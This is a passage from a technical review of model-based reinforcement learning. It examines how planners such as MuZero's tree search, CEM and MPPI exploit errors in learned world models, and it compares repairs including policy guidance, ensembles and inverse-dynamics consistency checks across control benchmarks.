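Hamrick and colleagues tested how much the agents relied on their policy by replacing MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the search used the exact simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once and pick the one with the highest estimated value. This did substantially worse than following the policy without search.

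Five simulations is a very small search, so limiting search doesn't by itself prevent bad choices. Hamrick and colleagues think the value network made larger errors for actions the policy rarely took. But breadth-first search also keeps the highest value it finds instead of averaging, and chooses by value instead of visit count, so the collapse at larger budgets isn't due only to the missing policy.

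In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) directly measured the errors of the models MuZero learned for Cart Pole (balancing a pole), Lunar Lander (landing a simulated spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. They tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two, starting from states that the agents visited. The model predicted rewards less accurately for sequences that the agent was less likely to take.

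In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating policies that the same agents learned later. Even if a search through such a model finds a much better policy, it may not rate that policy as better.

He and colleagues then compared searches guided by the policy with searches that gave every action the same prior probability. They ran both kinds of search with the learned model and with the exact model, over a range of simulation counts. To focus on the model, they replaced the value network with random sequences of further actions.

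Without the policy, search through the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than with the exact model. With the policy, more simulations improved returns in all three tasks, though in Breakout search never did better than the policy alone.

This experiment helps separate the policy's two possible effects. He and colleagues found that removing the policy did more damage with the learned model in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and that the gap didn't close quickly as simulations increased. If the policy only saved search effort, removing it should do about as much damage with either model, and more simulations should make up for its absence. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also confirmed that the guided search explored futures that the model predicted more accurately.

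The policy therefore does more than reduce the amount of search, at least in these tasks. The effect may be exaggerated, because the random sequences ran for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, while training had unrolled the model for only 10. But guided search used sequences just as long and performed much better.

### When the planner and policy disagree

TD-MPC2, a system for continuous control, combines MPPI with a trained policy and a value network. Its planner looks only a few steps ahead, so it relies heavily on the value estimate at the end of each plan. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *TD-M(PC)²* that this estimate can be far too high. They compared the network's estimates with the average return from 100 episodes in which the agent followed the policy without planning.

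| Task | Numbers per action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid sliding task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running task | 61 | 2,159% |

They trace the problem to a mismatch in training. The value network estimates the policy's return, but the planner chooses the actions in the training data. If the network overrates an action that the policy would take but the planner avoids, the agent never tries it and so never learns that it is bad. An agent that followed the policy directly would try the action and soon correct the estimate.

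Lin and colleagues prove that if the planner and policy earn different returns, they must also act differently in some state:

$$\max_s D_{TV}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{2R_{\max}}\,\bigl|J^{\pi} - J^{\pi'}\bigr|$$

$D_{TV}$ measures the difference between the two sets of action probabilities, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The result supports their explanation only very weakly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, returns can differ by at most 100, so the guaranteed difference in behaviour is never more than 0.005.

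A large overestimate also doesn't prove that the planner chooses badly, because it may still rank the plans correctly. Better evidence is that performance improved by large margins, especially on the 61-dimensional humanoid tasks, when Lin and colleagues trained the policy to stay close to the planner's past actions. They left the planner itself unrestricted because they expected restricting it to reduce exploration.

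The value network can also underestimate returns, which makes the planner more likely to overlook a good plan than to pick an overrated one. On Dog Run, Spieler and Behnke used TD-MPC2's value networks to evaluate episodes from BMPC, a related system with a much stronger policy. Networks trained without a planner greatly underestimated these episodes and predicted nearly the same value for all of them. Networks trained with MPPI made much smaller errors, perhaps because its random candidates had led the agent to try actions the policy would have missed.

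None of these measurements shows how returns change when a trained TD-MPC2 agent searches harder. Spieler and Behnke's earlier comparison shows that MPPI does better than the policy alone, but it tests only one search budget, so returns could still decline at larger ones.

### Choosing among proposals

Alrasheed and colleagues tested a planner that considers only the policy's own proposals. The policy was $\pi_0$, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, and they fine-tuned it on Meta-World. At each decision, the policy proposed eight action sequences. The learned model predicted where each would lead, and the robot carried out the first two actions of the sequence predicted to come closest to a nearby target.

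Over 16 tasks, this raised success from 65% to 77%, and no task got worse. The policy alone had made a new proposal for each action, so Alrasheed and colleagues also tested it with two consecutive actions from one proposal. Selection succeeded in 45 episodes where that version failed, and failed in 2 where it succeeded. The targets came from an expert's run through the same episode, so the 77% overstates what the robot could achieve without that help.

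On the seven tasks where the policy had most room to improve, they replaced the learned model with other ways of scoring the same proposals. Scoring with the exact simulator showed that the learned model had achieved 82% of the possible gain. Scoring with an untrained model gave worse results than using the policy alone, so bad enough scoring can do harm even when the choice is among eight plausible proposals.

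They also varied the number of proposals on these seven tasks, testing 1, 8, 16 and 32. Success peaked at 16. This could be an early sign of exploitation, noise, or a lack of better proposals. Repeating the test at 32 proposals with the simulator would help distinguish between these explanations.

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with models that generate video of what an agent would see. It reports that more computation on planning substantially improved success. In one test, an agent had to find where in a building a photograph was taken. The model helped only with navigation, so this test isolates the choice among plans fairly well.

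| Source of proposals | Without a model | With the best listed model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hand-written rule | 3 of 144 episodes | 33 of 144 |
| Large vision-language model | 51 of 144 episodes | 58 of 144 |

The model helped the hand-written rule much more, although the rule was nearly useless by itself. A planner evidently needs only some of a policy's proposals to be good. On four Meta-World tasks with new objects or movements, Alrasheed and colleagues' policy rarely produced any good proposals, and choosing among them raised success only from 2.5% to 6.2%.

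### How far can the search move from the policy?

The protection depends on how tightly the policy constrains the search. With proposal selection, there is a simple limit. If the policy proposes a certain kind of overrated plan with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent proposals is of that kind is

$$1-(1-p)^N \le Np$$

A plan with a probability of one in 1,000 has at most a 0.8% chance of appearing among 8 proposals and a 3.2% chance among 32. But if an agent makes 100 decisions in an episode and the probability stays the same throughout, such a plan will appear at least once in 55% of episodes with 8 proposals and in 96% with 32. More proposals can therefore cause harm, but when the agent replans after two actions, one bad choice may not matter much.

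In MuZero's tree search, the policy constrains the choice of actions less as the search grows. For an untried action to which the policy gives a 1% probability, the second term in the selection formula is about 0.09 after 50 simulations and 0.32 after 625. Since $Q$ lies between 0 and 1, a long search will eventually try actions that a short one would ignore. This fits the declines that Hamrick and colleagues found at large budgets, although they didn't test whether trying unlikely actions caused those declines.

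If a planner uses the policy's proposals only as a starting point, each round of CEM or MPPI can move further from them. This may be why the INTACT agent, whose search starts from a trained network's proposals, did worse on Reacher when Li and colleagues gave it more candidates.

Keeping the search close to the policy can also make it miss good plans. On four variants of familiar Meta-World tasks, Alrasheed and colleagues' policy succeeded in 25.0% of episodes alone and 48.7% when a planner used the learned model to choose among its proposals. CEM, which searched through the model without a policy, succeeded in 98.8%. Both planners used targets from an expert's run, but they generated their candidates differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison. With targets that close, the wider search found good plans that the policy seldom proposed, and any exploitation of the model did little harm.

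## Can bad plans be detected or prevented?

A planner that stays close to a trained policy is less likely to reach overrated plans, but it may also miss good ones. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the search wide and detect or discourage the overrated plans.

These repairs are also evidence about why plans fail. If a penalty on implausible plans raises real success while the learned model stays the same, model exploitation probably contributed to the failures. This isn't certain, because the penalty may also lead the search to good plans it would otherwise have missed.

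A useful fix also has to keep working as the search gets stronger. A penalty gives the planner one more quantity to optimize, and if a network computes the penalty, the planner may exploit errors in that network too.

### Detecting a failed plan before executing it

Tian and colleagues tested whether any score could separate failing plans from working ones. They took problems that CEM had solved in some round and looked at its plans from later rounds, some of which still worked while others had become adversarial. The table gives each score's AUROC, which is the chance that a failing plan scores as more suspicious than a working one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

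| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

None of these scores is reliable enough for deciding whether to execute a plan. The third row also slightly overstates performance, because it gives the best result among several scores.

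The first three scores use only the predicted states, which the planner has already optimized. Let $d(z)$ be the distance from a state $z$ to the nearest training example. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lvert d(\hat z_H) - d(z_g)\rvert \;\le\; \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert$$

The right-hand side is the square root of the predicted cost, which the planner minimizes. After a thorough search, the predicted end state is therefore about as novel as the goal image, whether or not the plan works. The goal image looks familiar because it is a real image from the environment. Tian and colleagues found that all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real frame.

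The last two scores use the planned actions, which the planner doesn't directly push towards familiar values. They do a little better on Wall, where failed plans often contain oversized actions. On Cube, nearly all actions are within the training range, so there is little to detect.

Executing a plan gives much better information about whether it is bad. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) studies models that predict actions and future observations together, and measures how closely the predicted observations match what the agent observes when it carries out the actions. An agent could replan when the two differ, but only after taking the first bad actions.

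Bad plans may be preventable even when they are hard to detect. A detector has to judge plans across different problems, while a planner only has to rank candidates for the same problem. A penalty that is usually larger for overrated candidates can improve that ranking even if it misses some failures.

### Limiting what the planner can choose

The idea of restricting a planner because its model is wrong predates latent world models. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) used the term "planner overfitting" for behaviour that an agent optimizes to exploit errors in its model. The paper compared this to a statistical model that fits a small data set too closely.

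Suppose that a planner may choose any policy $p$ in a set $\Pi$. Let $J(p)$ be the policy's real return, $\hat J(p)$ its predicted return, and $\hat p$ the policy with the highest predicted return. If $J^*$ is the best possible real return, then

$$J^* - J(\hat p) \;\le\; \Bigl[J^* - \max_{p \in \Pi} J(p)\Bigr] + 2 \max_{p \in \Pi} \lvert J(p) - \hat J(p) \rvert$$

Adding policies to the set can only lower the first term, because a better policy may become available, and can only raise the second, because the model may badly misjudge one of the new policies. The best set size therefore depends on the model's accuracy. But the two terms give only an upper limit on the loss, so they don't prove that a larger set will lower real returns.

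Arumugam and colleagues also observed a fall in real returns in an experiment where they trained policy networks with 1 to 2,000 hidden units inside a learned model of Lunar Lander. Larger networks kept scoring better in the model, but above about 250 units they did worse in the real environment. A larger network lets the optimizer search a wider range of behaviour, so this is evidence of harm from stronger optimization. The evidence concerns policies trained in advance, though, not plans that an agent searches for as it acts.

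They also tried planning as if the agent would sometimes act at random, which makes it harder to tailor a policy to the details of a faulty model. On small random problems, a moderate amount of assumed randomness gave the best real results. The best amount was smaller when the model had more training data.

An obvious way to restrict a planner like CEM is to keep every action within the range of the training data. As noted earlier, this raised success to 52% on Wall, but it lowered success from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom.

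In TwoRoom, the limit lowered the adversarial rate from 7% to 1%, but success also fell, so a lower adversarial rate doesn't necessarily mean better planning. Together, the success and adversarial rates imply that CEM solved about 71% of problems in at least one round with the limit, compared with about 83% without it. The planner lost fewer working plans partly because it found fewer. Tian and colleagues report the limit's effect only for searches of 30 rounds, so it's unclear whether a longer search would find more bad plans within the allowed range.

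Stopping the search early raised success on the Wall task to 56%, slightly more than limiting the actions did. This method has no penalty for the search to exploit, but the right stopping point varies between tasks, and someone has to execute plans on practice problems to find a good one.

### Limiting the noise behind a plan

*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a softer limit in its planner, ID-WM. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data, generates states that the agent could reach within about 25 steps. CEM searches over the noise to find a chain of these states leading to the goal. A second CEM search then finds actions to reach each state.

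Training teaches the diffusion model to turn ordinary Gaussian noise into reachable states, but the planner could choose extreme noise that produces impossible jumps. ID-WM therefore adds a penalty to the predicted cost:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \operatorname{mean}_i \bigl[\max(0,\, \lvert z_i \rvert - \tau)^p\bigr]$$

Here $z_i$ is one of the noise values. With the paper's settings, $\tau = 2$ and $p = 1$, the penalty is zero for values between −2 and 2 and grows steadily outside that range.

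Zhou and colleagues tested this repair under stronger search. They report that success rose as CEM drew more samples at each level, and that planning with the penalty consistently did better than planning without it. The result is encouraging, but the test of exploitation was mild. They always kept the best 10% of samples, so larger searches were no more selective within a round, and they didn't vary the number of rounds. The agent could also replan up to 15 times, which may have hidden some bad plans.

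The penalty is a fixed formula, so it has no learned errors to exploit, but it treats each noise value separately. A state in the basic PushT version has 8 numbers, so a plan with five intermediate states has 40 noise values. If all 40 were 1.9, the penalty would be zero, even though random sampling would almost never produce that combination. The diffusion model might handle it badly. On Cube, CEM similarly found bad plans made of individually ordinary actions.

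### Penalizing disagreement between models

Networks trained separately on the same task tend to agree where they have plenty of data and differ where they don't. PETS, which Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses an ensemble of such networks and averages their predictions of a plan's return. If one of five networks overestimates the return by 10 points and the other four are right, the average is 2 points too high.

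Averaging the networks' predictions alone isn't enough against a strong optimizer. Boney and colleagues found that Adam failed with PETS models on Half-cheetah until they added their denoising penalty. Later methods also lower a plan's score when the networks' predictions differ.

Tian and colleagues tried this on Wall with the released predictor and four that they had retrained. Success rose from 39% to 61%, a larger gain than from stopping early. The gain supports the idea that CEM was exploiting errors that differ between networks.

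However, an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. If the four new predictors learned from the same faulty positions as the original, all five would underestimate how far an action moves the agent, and a planner could exploit that error with little penalty because the predictors agree. A longer search with the ensemble would help test this, but the 61% figure comes from the usual search budget.

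### Checking the actions against the predicted movement

Planners usually score only the end of a plan. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) also checks the steps in between, using an inverse-dynamics network that infers the action connecting two successive states. If the inferred action differs from the planned one, the planned action probably wouldn't cause the movement the model predicted, so the planner adds a penalty.

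Seo and colleagues report better planning with four world models on six tasks, and the same accuracy as the ordinary planner with substantially less computation. These results show that the check can make a small search more effective, but not that it prevents a decline in a very long one.

The check is harder when a model predicts only one state for every five actions, as the models in Tian and colleagues' study do. In an open room, an agent that moves one unit in the first step and then stands still for four ends up in the same place as an agent that moves 0.2 units in the same direction in each of the five steps. The states before and after the five steps show the total movement but not the separate actions.

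An inverse-dynamics network can then do no better than guess an average, such as 0.2 for every step. Measured action by action, the squared error for the first agent's plan is $0.8^2 + 4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.8$, although the model predicted its movement perfectly. In general, for a block $a$ of $k$ actions and a network's guess $\tilde g$, the error splits into two parts:

$$\lVert \tilde g - a \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{k} \lVert s(\tilde g) - s(a) \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde g^{\perp} - a^{\perp} \rVert^2$$

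Here $s$ is the sum of the actions in a block, and $\perp$ marks what remains of each action after subtracting the block's average. If only the sum affects the next state, the second part penalizes good plans for details that can't be inferred from the states.

The round-trip check that Tian and colleagues developed therefore keeps only the sum. They train a small network $g$ on pairs of real, encoded frames to infer the sum of the actions between them. During planning, they apply it to the predicted states and measure the mismatch:

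$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \rVert^2$$

The planner then minimizes the predicted cost plus a weighted penalty:

$$\hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a), \qquad \text{where } \lambda = \beta\,\sigma(\hat c) / \sigma(r)$$

In these formulas, $a_t$ is a block of five actions and $H$ is the number of blocks. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current round. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty varies as much between candidates as the predicted cost does, so it strongly influences which candidates survive.

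On TwoRoom, the network explained 96% of the variance in the sums on held-out data. A network trained to infer the separate actions did slightly worse than always guessing the average. Making it more than twenty times larger hardly helped, because the states don't contain the missing information.

With the world model unchanged, the round-trip check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Success on Cube rose from 64% to 79%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time.

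With the same data and network but ACID's target of separate actions, planning succeeded 64% of the time on Wall and 71% on Cube. With replanning on Wall, this version succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 88% for ordinary CEM, so a badly chosen penalty can make planning worse. This test isn't a full replication of ACID, and the two methods have the same target when a model predicts a state after every action.

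### How much of the gain comes from preventing exploitation?

The improvement on Wall is strong evidence that exploitation was part of the problem there. The check improved the plans without correcting the model, and the resulting 76% is close to the 82% CEM achieved after fine-tuning on corrected positions. The failed plans commanded larger movements than their predicted states supported, the kind of mismatch the check penalizes.

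But search with the check must also have solved some problems that ordinary search failed in every round, so the check did more than preserve plans that CEM would otherwise have abandoned. On Cube, ordinary CEM solved 76% of problems in at least one round, while the final plan with the check solved 79%. For MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, the corresponding figures are 87% and 94%. Model errors may have sent those ordinary searches in the wrong direction from the start, or the penalty may have guided the planner to a better region.

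The check raised success for all seven planners with adversarial rates of 14% or more, and five of the gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 56% to 94%. On Reacher, success rose only from 37% to 41%, even though the adversarial rate had been 47%. Reacher's actions are joint torques, whose effects don't simply add up over a block.

None of the six planners with lower adversarial rates gained significantly, and five of them did slightly or clearly worse:

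| Task | Planner | Learned model | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 77% | 81% |
| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 82% | 81% |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 92% | 88% |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 86% | 80% |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 100% | 92% |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 67% | 52% |

The fall in the last row is a net loss of about 10 of the 45 problems CEM had solved. This may be because the result of pushing a block depends on the order of the pusher's movements as well as their sum.

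Across these settings and one other, the gain from the check rose with the adversarial rate (a rank correlation of 0.85). This fits the explanation that the check works by reducing exploitation. But the correlation may overstate the support for that explanation, because some planners with low adversarial rates already solved nearly every problem and had little room to improve.

### Does the check survive a stronger search?

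Tian and colleagues also ran the round-trip check with larger search budgets. Each cell gives success without the check, then with it.

| Search | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 candidates, 30 rounds | 39% → 76% | 64% → 79% | 77% → 81% |
| 900 candidates, 30 rounds | 45% → 78% | 59% → 78% | 76% → 85% |
| 300 candidates, 60 rounds | 28% → 65% | 64% → 82% | 75% → 80% |

With the check in place, tripling the candidates did no clear harm. Doubling the rounds was harmless on Cube and TwoRoom but lowered success on Wall from 76% to 65%. Ordinary CEM also lost 11 points on Wall between 30 and 60 rounds. The check made the plans much better at both round counts but did not reduce the loss between them.

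The planner may be exploiting the check as well as the model. Suppose the model prefers a bad plan to a good one. The check reverses that choice only if

$$\lambda\,\bigl[r(a_{\text{bad}}) - r(a_{\text{good}})\bigr] \;>\; \hat c(a_{\text{good}}) - \hat c(a_{\text{bad}})$$

A longer search can find bad plans with a smaller mismatch $r$, a lower predicted cost, or both. The inverse-dynamics network learned from real frames, so it may also make mistakes on the predicted states that the planner selects. To test this, the experimenters could execute the plans from round 60 and compare the network's outputs on the predicted states with its outputs on the real ones.

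Some bad plans could pass the check even if the inverse-dynamics network made no errors on familiar movements. For example, if the model wrongly moved the imagined agent through a wall at exactly the speed the actions command, the movement would still match the actions. The check is best suited to catching errors in how far or in which direction an action moves something.

The usefulness of checking whether predicted movements match the planned actions may also depend on how the world model was trained. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) uses an inverse-dynamics network during training to encourage predicted states to preserve information about the actions. This might improve predictions, but it could also teach the model to predict movements that match the planned actions even when the real movements wouldn't. A mismatch would then be a weaker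 warning sign.

### Scoring the goal in two ways

Latent Energy Action Planning (LEAP), the planner that Pham and Bera propose, adds a second measure of whether a plan reaches its goal. A small network called a decoder, $D$, converts LeWM's image features into a numerical description of the scene. The planner then minimizes

$$E(a) = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 + \frac{10}{2m} \sum_{k=H-1}^{H} \lVert D(\hat z_k) - y_g \rVert^2$$

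where $y_g$ is the numerical description of the goal and $m$ is how many numbers it contains. The second term covers the last two predicted states. It helps when two scenes have similar image features but differ in a way that matters for the task.

LEAP averaged 94.8% success over four tasks, compared with 77.5% for CEM with the same LeWM models. LEAP adds a second measure of the goal to the score used to choose plans, but it also starts from a trained network's proposal, improves the plan with a gradient method called L-BFGS and forces the final actions into the allowed range. In trials that separated these planner changes from the new score, CEM averaged 77.0%, LEAP's planner with the original score 91.0%, and the full system 96.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the planner and its starting point, and only 5.5 points came from the second measure of the goal.

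The second measure is also a limited defence against model exploitation, because both terms depend on the same predicted states. If the model wrongly predicts that a plan reaches the goal, the decoder's output will probably match the goal too. Pham and Bera found that adding the term lowered the decoded error of the first plan in 89% of starts. This shows that the optimization worked, but the decoded error is calculated from the model's prediction, not from the plan's real outcome.

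They also tested LEAP with different amounts of optimization, using 50 episodes per task:

| L-BFGS iterations | PushT | Cube | Reacher | TwoRoom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 98% | 88% | 98% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 94% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 96.5% |
| 20 | 92% | 96% | 78% | 98% | 91.0% |

Doubling the iterations from 10 to 20 lowered success on every task, with 11 fewer successes overall in 200 episodes. If the two settings were equally good, a difference that large would occur at most about 4% of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline, because Pham and Bera chose 10 iterations partly because of its results in these same trials.

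Exploitation may explain the decline, especially on Reacher, where the loss was largest. Another possible explanation is that LEAP limits the actions only after optimization. A longer optimization may move them further outside the allowed range, and forcing them back would then change the plan more. Running 20 iterations with the original score alone would show whether the second measure reduces the decline. Recording the predicted score after the actions are back in range would help distinguish the two explanations.
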